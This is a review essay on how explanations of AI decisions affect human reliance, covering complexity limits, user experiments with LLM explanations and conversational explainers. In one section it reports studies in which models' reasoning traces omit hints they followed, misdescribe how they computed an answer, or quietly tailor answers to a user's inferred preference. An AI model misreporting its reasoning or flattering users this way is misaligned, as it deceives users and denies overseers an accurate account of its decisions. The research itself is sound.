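Some models have no good short explanation. Suppose a model answers yes or no to loan applicants on the basis of 20 yes-or-no facts, so that there are about a million possible applicants, and each answer was set by a coin toss. There are far too few short explanations to match most of the possible patterns of answers. It is almost certain that every explanation shorter than about 180,000 bits, or seven or eight pages of text, gives the wrong answer for at least a quarter of the applicants. (Rao states this for explanations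 nearly as long as the full list of answers, which is too strong, but the argument works up to about 18% of that length.) Useful models are not random. They work because repayment follows patterns, which a short explanation can capture.

Kolmogorov complexity is also an odd measure of what a person can understand. A sequence of numbers that looks random has low complexity if a few lines of code can generate it, even if nobody could predict the numbers by reading the code. A long list of exceptions to a lending rule has high complexity, but a person can easily look up an exception in it.

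### Errors that may not matter to the explainee

A loan officer usually needs only an explanation that is accurate for the current applicant and perhaps for similar people. Rao proves that, for a given level of complexity, the best explanation of a small region of the model's inputs is at least as accurate as the best explanation of the whole model, if both are judged by their worst error. Rao also claims that local explanations can be much shorter, but the proof doesn't count the space needed to store the model's answers within the region.

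Many explanations aren't meant to copy the model. A counterfactual explanation, such as the one about an income 3,000 euros higher, can be exactly true of a model of any complexity, and Rao's theorem doesn't apply to it.

In practice, a system also receives only a small part of its possible inputs. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter article about Rao's work, gives the example of a model that reads retinal scans. A simple explanation might differ from the model only on combinations of measurements that no human eye could produce.

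For models whose outputs change smoothly, Rao gives an upper limit on the explanation length needed to keep the error below $\delta$. The limit grows roughly as $(1/\delta)^d$, where $d$ is the number of input features. If real cases vary in only a few independent ways, the number of those ways replaces $d$. With 1,000 features, an error of 0.1 and cases that vary in only ten ways, the limit falls from about $10^{1000}$ to $10^{10}$, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Ten billion is still far more than anyone could read, but a particular model may need much less than the limit. For example, a model that adds up 1,000 weighted features needs only a list of 1,000 weights.

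The reassurance lasts only as long as the cases stay the same. Suppose the bank has lent only to salaried workers, and the explanations have matched the risk model for years. If the bank starts lending to the self-employed, the explanations may not match the model for the new applicants, but they would look the same to the officer as the earlier, accurate ones.

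## Experiments on explanations written by language models

The loan officer could not see that the explanations had stopped matching the risk model. People who use language models are always in roughly the same position. A language model nearly always explains its answers in fluent prose, even when nobody has asked. It produces these explanations by predicting text, as it does everything else it writes, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe how the model reached its answers.

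*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models' habit of explaining their answers comes from training, because people tend to prefer long, detailed answers and developers tune models to those preferences. The researchers also watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its explanations were somewhat faithful accounts of how it reached its answers, some because it cited sources and others because it showed its working in steps. Three others, who knew a lot about language models, rejected the idea outright.

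### How faithful the text is

To test faithfulness, researchers often add a suggested answer to a question, then check whether the model follows the hint and whether its reasoning trace mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of this kind, including one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

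Researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

Traces are not always this misleading. Barez and colleagues mention a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to reach the answer, but also that models often keep "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer. Earlier work cited in *Lie to Me* (2026) found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other language models, at least for one kind of hint.

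The newest measurement comes from Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received a cue about what the user would like to hear, either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material such as emails. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool the model had apparently used to look it up. The researchers then counted how many of the answers that went along with the user's preference had a reasoning trace that recorded the decision to tailor the answer.

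All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another. They also all recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. The exact rates depend on which AI model does the scoring, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates themselves. Users who read the trace of an assistant with access to their inbox are therefore more likely to miss such a decision when the preference came from an email than when they stated it themselves.

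As Fok and Weld argued, though, even an unfaithful explanation can help with a single decision if people can use it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Arguments for an answer, and arguments against it

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment on top of a $3 fee.

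Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, or a two-sided explanation that argued for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False-trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
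| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more of the wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. The abstract calls both "persuasive but not informative", which doesn't fit the results for the trace and fits those for the one-sided explanation only a little better.

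The introduction to their paper goes further and states that both formats significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. In fact, the false-trust rate was highest, at 47.3%, among people who had no explanation. Palod and colleagues concede this in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer without an explanation. That is probably true, but it also means that every kind of explanation they tested gave people some help.

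The two-sided explanation did best on wrong answers, and it is the only format that Palod and colleagues credit with improving people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this is weak. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. The trace also produced as many correct judgments as the two-sided explanation.

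Participants' own ratings are more worrying, because people felt they understood R1 best when they read explanations it hadn't written. For each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after R1 had answered, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces.

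People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't, but they judged correctly less often when they found it helpful (56% against 67%). They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right. Either way, a developer who picked the format users rated most helpful would have picked the one that led people to accept the most wrong answers.

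Making a one-sided argument more forceful doesn't seem to improve decisions either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases. A quarter saw nothing else, and the rest also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

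Accuracy hardly changed as the explanations became more persuasive, although the researchers had expected it to fall. People followed the AI more often when they had explanations, but only the neutral style produced a statistically significant increase. The extreme style slowed people's decisions, and its exaggerated and manipulative language may have put them off.

With explanations, participants followed the AI more often but didn't become more accurate, even though the AI was fairly accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance came in cases where the AI was wrong. The same pattern appeared in the beer-review experiment, where the explanations were highlighted words instead of stories. Participants in the newer experiment didn't benefit from the explanations even though they learned after each decision whether they had been right.

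### Length and stated doubt

People may also respond to features of the text that have little to do with the argument. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right from the model's text alone.

The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its answer and which users don't normally see. Their measure of how well someone separates right answers from wrong ones is

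$$\text{AUC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $C_{\text{right}}$ is the confidence in a randomly chosen right answer and $C_{\text{wrong}}$ is the confidence in a randomly chosen wrong one. Coin-tossing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models had useful information about their own reliability, and very little of it reached the reader.

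Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Some explanations gave no reasons, only a line such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at judging whether it was correct. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single line, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

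Explanations that expressed doubt were more useful. When the researchers told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, people's confidence rose and fell with the wording. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. This last result is partly simulated, because the researchers selected matching cases from the data they already had rather than showing matched explanations to a new group of people.

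Matched wording helped participants judge the AI better, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Someone who spots a bad answer still needs some knowledge of the subject, or somewhere to look it up, to find the right one.

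### Sources and evidence

Kim and colleagues tested whether giving people sources to check makes a difference. In their main experiment, 308 people answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a made-up AI system whose text the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses included an explanation, some included links to three sources, and others included both or neither.

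| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions people got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of people's accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong. People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of an earlier group answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one.

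Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in accepted wrong answers. Explanations also seem to have satisfied people's curiosity. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of people who saw only the answer wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation.

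Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people got 37% of the questions right if they clicked and 24% if they didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The links were all real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every link a language model provides.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves, and the researchers had planned to make use of such cases. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations and still accepted 70% of those with contradictory ones.

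*Show me the evidence* describes an experiment that made checking easier by letting participants open two evidence documents on the same page. The 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. A third group saw the verdict and a certainty score without an explanation.

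Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and they named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. The explanations made no clear difference to how often people followed the AI. When the AI was wrong, 35.5% followed it with no explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of its verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of its certainty.

The experiment had no group without documents, so it can't show whether the documents protected people from persuasive text. People could also choose "do more research" without penalty, which probably made them more cautious than they would be at work. The explanations reduced checking. Of the people who had no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Some participants found documents with many statistics more credible, although they didn't know who had written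 them.

Experienced people may use explanations better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) report on two trivia tournaments in which 23 seasoned quiz players worked in teams with a choice of 16 AI systems. For one type of question, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Picking the better of the two AIs every time would have given 78%. Teams seldom gave up a right answer for a wrong one from an AI.

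Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. Explanations were not randomly assigned, however, so this difference may reflect better AI systems citing more clues. Players also favoured explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question, but those features predicted the AI's accuracy less well than its understanding of the question and the coherence of its reasoning. Citing evidence was the only feature that ranked high both as a predictor of accuracy and as something players trusted. Players relied on explanations for only 4% of revised answers. Far more often, they chose an answer because both AIs had given it.

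### Why some formats help

The more useful formats gave people either something to check, such as a source, or a reason to doubt, such as a counterargument, a contradiction or an "I'm not sure". A reason to doubt is only useful, however, if it turns up more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose a warning sign accompanies a share $w$ of the AI's wrong answers and a share $r$ of its right ones. For someone who sees the sign,

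$$\text{odds that the answer is wrong} = \text{odds before seeing the sign} \times \frac{w}{r}$$

If the AI is wrong one time in five, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 4. A sign that appears with 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones multiplies those odds by four, so an answer with the sign is as likely to be wrong as right. A disclaimer at the foot of every response appears equally often with wrong and right answers, so it gives no information about whether a particular answer is wrong.

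In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a contradiction in an explanation was an excellent sign that the answer was wrong, because none of the explanations for right answers contained one. But nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers didn't contain one either. Contradictions may also be less common in ordinary use. The researchers got the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT to justify an answer they had chosen, and a model may contradict itself more often when justifying an answer it wouldn't have given on its own.

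A two-sided explanation always includes a case against the answer, so to judge the answer, readers have to notice how strong that case is. Palod and colleagues found that people given two-sided explanations accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people given no explanation, which is what one would expect if the objections were weaker when the answer was right. If a model could object equally convincingly to any answer, the format would only make people more cautious.

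Sources differ from explanations because they give the reader information the model didn't write. Whether readers check them depends largely on how easy it is. Most people ignored links that took them to another page, while participants in the fact-checking task could open a document without leaving the page. The fact-checking task may also have seemed more serious, so convenience may not be the only reason for the difference.

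### When the AI is usually right

Half of the AI's answers were wrong in the experiments with exam problems, trivia questions and fact-checks. Researchers choose such a high error rate because a more accurate AI would make too few mistakes to study. But the error rate can change which format performs best.

If R1 had been right on nine in ten of the exam problems, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, those shown reasoning traces would have judged 72% of the answers correctly, and those shown one-sided explanations 71%. People shown two-sided explanations would have judged 66% correctly, because they rejected more right answers. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 90%. People shown two-sided explanations would still have accepted the fewest wrong answers, so this format might be worth using where mistakes are serious. People would probably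 also come to trust a more accurate AI more, and nobody knows how that would affect the results for each format.

Another limit is that the models used, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, have all since been overtaken. A newer model is less likely to give population figures that contradict its own answer, so its remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. Marusich and colleagues generated new explanations with more recent models, found them similar to the old ones and don't expect people to respond very differently. Their expectation seems reasonable for the effects of length and fluency, which depend on how people read.

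Most of these experiments also gave people a single fixed response, whereas a real user can reply. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, let 77 people talk freely with a chatbot while they solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in its responses. People who let more of the errors into their work tended to skip the instructions and to copy and paste whole passages. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and asked the chatbot about it, but then accepted it.

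## Experiments on explanation as an exchange with the listener's beliefs

The people who asked a chatbot about a doubtful statement treated the chatbot as they would another person. In everyday life, people mostly get explanations in conversation, where the explainer can adjust the explanation if the listener looks puzzled. Conversation also gives the listener's existing beliefs more influence, because those beliefs affect what the listener asks and which answers satisfy them.

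### Explaining as conversation

The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explaining is a form of conversation, in which the explainer tries to fill a gap in a particular listener's knowledge. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, brought this idea and related work from the social sciences to explainable AI in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

On this view, someone who asks "why?" usually means "why this rather than that?" An applicant who asks why a bank refused them a loan may be thinking of a colleague who got one on the same salary, or of the loan the bank gave them last year. The two questions need different answers. The applicant also expects to hear only a few of the causes. The bank's limited funds play a part in every refusal, but mentioning them wouldn't help. The applicant then judges the answer against what they already believe, and may ask again.

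A feature attribution meets few of these expectations. It usually compares the case with an average one, even if the person had a different comparison in mind, and everyone gets the same chart.

People may also read more into an explanation than its designer intended. Miller cites a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people attributed beliefs, desires and intentions to moving shapes, and he expects people to think of AI in the same terms. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) cites evidence that both laypeople and computer science students specialising in AI infer human-like minds from AI explanations, especially explanations in ordinary language.

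Rohlfing and colleagues (2021) went further, describing explanation as something the two parties construct together. The explainer keeps checking what the listener has understood ("monitoring") and adjusts the help to match ("scaffolding"). They discover the gap in the listener's knowledge as they talk, so it isn't fixed in advance. An earlier review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), says that each side also needs some idea of what the other thinks. By contrast, the explainer in the search for shared concepts learned only that an attempt had failed.

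### What people compare an explanation with

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) expresses the role of prior beliefs as a formula. It proposes that people with no other information assume an AI decides as they would. When they see the AI's explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given for each possible answer. The more closely the two match for an answer, the more likely they think it is that the AI gave that answer.

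Suppose someone looks at a photograph and thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI will label it "cat" and a 20% chance that it will choose "dog". They then see a saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the photograph that counted most. The map is at distance 3 from the one they would have drawn to justify "cat", but only 1 from the one they would have drawn for "dog". If the likelihood of seeing a map falls exponentially with its distance, Bayes' rule gives

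$$P(\text{cat} \mid \text{map}) = \frac{0.8 \times \exp(-3)}{0.8 \times \exp(-3) + 0.2 \times \exp(-1)} \approx \frac{0.040}{0.040 + 0.074} \approx 0.35$$

The person now expects "dog". Perhaps the map marked a collar and a lead and ignored the animal's face.

Yang and colleagues define distance as $\lambda(1 - s)$, where $s$ is the similarity of the two maps, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same pattern, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps diverge. If $\lambda$ were 4, similarities of 0.25 and 0.75 would give the distances in the example.

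They tested the theory with 89 photographs, of which an image classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants had to pick which of two labels the AI had given, one of which was always the true label. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw saliency maps. Other participants drew around the parts of each photograph that they thought mattered for a given label, and the averaged drawings stood in for people's own explanations.

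Without maps, people expected the AI to give the true label 73% of the time, although it had done so for only a third of the photographs. This fits the idea that people assume the AI decides as they do. Maps raised the share of correct predictions by 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong. They lowered it by about 3 points when the AI was right, a drop that could easily be due to chance. On 33 of the 89 photographs, the maps made people's predictions worse.

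The beer-review experiment had roughly the opposite result: explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that participants already knew the AI's answer, so the highlighted words looked like arguments for it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people had to work out the answer from the map, so they could only treat a strange map as a clue to it.

The theory predicted people's answers well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the photographs between its predictions and how often people were right about the AI. Some of that success comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers took from people's answers to the same photographs. A version of the formula that ignored the maps did significantly worse, so the comparison of maps also contributed.

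The experiment is weaker evidence about individuals. The theory is that each person compares the AI's explanation with their own, but the researchers used group averages. They also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew around the true label, because their drawings differed too much from everyone else's. Some of the 95 were probably careless, but others may have had different ideas about what matters in a picture.

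Starting beliefs can also come from early experience with a system. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes one in which people who saw an AI's strengths first then relied on it too much and made significantly more errors.

### What people keep from an explanation

Explanations can also change what people believe about the world. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) asked 607 laypeople to play lenders in a game. For each borrower, a participant could keep ten units of money or lend them. Lenders doubled their money if the borrower repaid and lost it all otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study.

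Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and agreeableness. They judged ten borrowers on their own, then twenty others with an AI's prediction, and then the first ten again without help. One group saw only the predictions, and the other also saw LIME bars showing how much each trait contributed to each prediction.

| Share of decisions that earned the most | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
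|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explanations made people's decisions worse, even after the explanations were removed. The main cause was that participants already distrusted competitive borrowers, and the bars showed competitiveness counting against repayment. Participants used that part of the explanation as a reason to reject the AI's prediction when it said a highly competitive borrower would repay. In these cases, people with explanations refused the loan 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people without them.

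Participants learned selectively. At the start, they gave agreeableness more weight than any other trait, but the bars showed that it hardly mattered. They gave it 45% less weight while the bars were on screen, then went back to their old view. The bars for competitiveness and patience matched what they already thought, and they kept giving those traits more weight afterwards.

A second study, of 153 people who worked in the property business, measured beliefs directly. Participants estimated how much a balcony, the city and the local share of Green voters added to or took off an apartment's price per square metre. They then priced eight apartments, some of them with an AI's help, and gave their estimates again. Bauer and colleagues treated each later belief as a weighted combination of the earlier belief and the explanation:

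$$\text{later belief} = a \times \text{earlier belief} + b \times \text{explanation}$$

When participants had been confident, $b$ was about 0.45 if the explanation agreed with them on whether the feature raised or lowered the price, and 0.15 if it didn't. For example, if the explanations valued a balcony at 1,000 euros per square metre, they would add about 450 euros to the later estimate of a confident agent who already thought balconies raised prices, but only about 150 euros if the agent had thought balconies lowered prices. When participants had been less confident, agreement made no clear difference.

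Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with their beliefs. That is true only if the person already knows how reliable the explanations are. An experienced agent who has good reason to think balconies raise prices also has reason to doubt a system whose explanations imply the opposite. The lenders in the game are harder to excuse, since they had no such experience and weighing explanations this way reduced their earnings.

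The estate agents then priced an apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany. Its housing market is very different from those of Frankfurt and Cologne, where the earlier apartments were.

| Average price per square metre in Chemnitz | Few Green voters | Many Green voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | €4,752 | €5,231 | €479 |
| Prediction only | €5,141 | €4,600 | −€541 |
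| Prediction and explanation | €3,140 | €6,092 | €2,952 |

In the explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, the difference between districts with many and few Green voters was about €1,265. Agents who had seen these explanations assumed a difference more than twice as large in Chemnitz, a city the AI had told them nothing about. These averages come from small groups, and the effect for districts with many Green voters was only marginally significant. These agents' estimates for Chemnitz were not clearly more or less accurate than the other agents'. Even so, a loan officer who learns from one system's explanations might apply what they learned to borrowers the system was never meant to assess.

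### When people overrule an AI

Existing beliefs can also protect people from an AI's mistakes. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud while judging either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions a biography described. They judged 16 cases alone, then again with an AI that was right on ten of them.

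They also saw a LIME explanation for half the cases. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's answer and the true one.

| Share of correct decisions | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with the AI and LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with the AI and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

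Participants overruled the AI when they already had a strong view of the answer, when they disagreed with the weight an explanation gave to some feature, or when they saw signs that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case. In an example of the first situation, one participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods earn well, and ignored the AI's prediction for such a driver.

LIME explanations seem to have weakened people's own judgment. Participants said the coloured words led them to scan the highlights instead of reading the biography. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, their final answer was right 13 out of 31 times with LIME, compared with 24 out of 38 times when they were shown similar cases. Some followed the AI even though they found its highlighted words meaningless.

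Participants found it easier to set similar cases aside until they had formed a view. Sometimes the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, which was a clear warning because this never happened when it was right about the case in hand. With this warning, participants correctly overruled the AI 20 times out of 23. When the AI was wrong without it, they did so only 14 times out of 55.

The warning depends on people knowing the true answers to the similar cases, as a bank would for old loans. When people were wrong at first and the AI was right, they ended up with the right answer less often with examples (62% of cases) than with LIME (71%). The sample was small and highly educated, and 42% of participants considered themselves experts in machine learning, so the reasoning they described is more informative than the exact percentages.

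### Systems that answer questions

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets people ask their own questions about a predictive model in ordinary English. A language model translates each question into a command, such as "rank the features for patients over 30". A separate program runs the command and puts the result into a prepared sentence. This prevents the language model from inventing the answer, although it can still misunderstand the question and produce the wrong command.

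The researchers compared TalkToModel with a dashboard of charts and menus. Forty-five health workers and 13 people trained in machine learning used both to answer questions about a model that predicts diabetes. The health workers answered about 79% of all questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The typical question took participants 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

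The questions tested whether people could find a fact about the model, such as whether glucose counted for more than age. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions that required several steps through the menus. The study is good evidence that conversation makes facts about a model easier to find, but it didn't measure whether people then relied on the model appropriately.

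*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) did measure this, using loan applications. Each of the 306 participants first decided alone whether an applicant was creditworthy, and most could then revise the decision after seeing an AI's advice. Some explored explanations on a dashboard, and others through conversation. Both groups could find out which features mattered most, what would change the result, and what the AI would predict for an altered application.

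Conversation improved understanding and trust a little. People relied too much on the AI with either interface, and more so when language models ran the conversation. He et al. suspect that the illusion of explanatory depth contributed to this overreliance, and suggest that fluent answers also made the explanations more plausible. Both ideas fit the results, but the experiment did not isolate either cause.

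Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, also found that people who could question a loan system reported the highest trust in it. Participants were more willing to accept a deliberately flawed version if they could challenge its reasoning. The study had only 15 participants across four kinds of explanation, so this result is only suggestive, but it is worrying because being able to ask questions did not make the flawed system any better.

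### Questions and hypotheses instead of answers

The system can also ask the questions. Danry and colleagues (2023) found that people judged logical arguments more accurately when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it stated the cause. In the loan case, the system might ordinarily state that the applicant is a poor risk because they have changed jobs three times. It could instead ask whether changing jobs three times really makes someone less likely to repay. The officer then has to supply the missing step, and may notice that all three moves came with a raise.

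Questions still direct attention, so an officer who is asked only about job changes may never think about the applicant's savings. The approach also works best when the person can answer by reasoning, as with a logical argument, and may help less when the answer depends on facts they don't have.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller went further and proposed that the system stop making recommendations. The officer would suggest a hypothesis, such as "this applicant will repay", and the system would set out the evidence for and against it. The officer could then do the same for the opposite hypothesis. Unlike someone given a two-sided explanation of the AI's answer, the officer would have no answer to defer to.

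Several experiments suggest why this might help. On the meal questions the AI got wrong, people who never saw its answer did best. Chen and colleagues' participants also resisted errors better when the format let them form their own view first.

Bauer and colleagues, however, found that people took in more of an explanation when it agreed with them, so an officer who chooses the hypothesis may attend mainly to the evidence in its favour. The evidence also comes from the same model, and a model that wrongly penalises the self-employed would count self-employment against every self-employed applicant. Where the AI is much better than the person, withholding its answer could also lead to larger errors. The estate agents who handed more apartments to the AI made much smaller errors, and they could not have done this if it had only given them evidence about hypotheses.

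### Language models as adaptive explainers

A language model could in principle do what Rohlfing and colleagues describe, because it can ask what the listener knows and rephrase its explanation. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*. They analysed conversations with 277 people who had up to 15 minutes to learn about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto. For some participants, the researchers told the model only to explain, while for others they also told it to check the listener's understanding and adapt.

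The adaptive version asked more questions, and people wrote to it more often. They also rated it higher on how well it worked with them (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.7), but they did not learn more from it.

| | Ordinary explainer | Adaptive explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating of understanding before (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Own rating of understanding after (1–5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Comprehension questions right | 75.1% | 74.6% |
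| Questions on using the knowledge right | 67.0% | 69.5% |

Fichtel and colleagues note that slightly more people did very well or very badly with the adaptive version, and suggest that it helped some people. This is weak evidence, because the scores were only a little more spread out, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points instead of 15.6. People who did more of the explaining themselves tended to score higher, which may be because explaining helps people learn or because people who understood more had more to explain.

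The model was better at asking about understanding than at responding to the answers. In the 14 adaptive conversations where someone signalled that they didn't understand, it tended to use simpler language afterwards when explaining sleep and black holes, but its explanations of Quarto became 38% more complex on a standard readability measure. Simpler sentences are only one way to adapt, though, and a confused player might have needed an example instead.

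Llama 3.1 is well behind current models, which may adapt much better. The participants were also learning about general topics, not deciding whether to trust an AI's answer. Still, how helpful people found the explainer did not match how much they learned, which is a reason not to judge newer systems by users' ratings.

### When adapting becomes persuasion

An explainer that knows a listener's beliefs can use them to get agreement. Verhagen and colleagues recommend that designers define an explanation's goal by combining its purpose, its user and the context. Their example of such a goal is convincing a conservative user to start exercising more. Many people would welcome that, but the same method could convince a particular borrower to accept an expensive loan.

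Yang and colleagues' theory shows how flattery could work. Suppose the person who thought the AI would probably choose "cat" sees exactly the map they would have drawn for "cat", and this map is at distance 2 from the one they would have drawn for "dog". Their confidence that the AI will choose "cat" rises from 80% to about 97%. The formula contains no term for whether the map is faithful, so a false map would raise their confidence just as much. Bauer and colleagues warn that misleading explanations would be most effective with people who already hold the false belief, and that the effect could spread to decisions the AI has no part in.

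People don't seem good at noticing deception. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) cites an experiment that found, according to its title, that deceptive AI systems that offer explanations are "just as convincing as honest ai systems". If so, how persuasive an explanation is doesn't indicate whether it is honest. Similarly, in a study by Jones and colleagues, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded participants about as often as an accurate one.

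An explanation can adapt to its listener without being deceptive. On Hilton's account, two people with different questions should get different parts of the truth. To identify flattery, researchers therefore need to measure how an explanation affects the listener's judgment, not just whether it changes with its audience.

One useful measure compares right and wrong answers:

$$D = \text{rise in acceptance of right answers} - \text{rise in acceptance of wrong answers}$$

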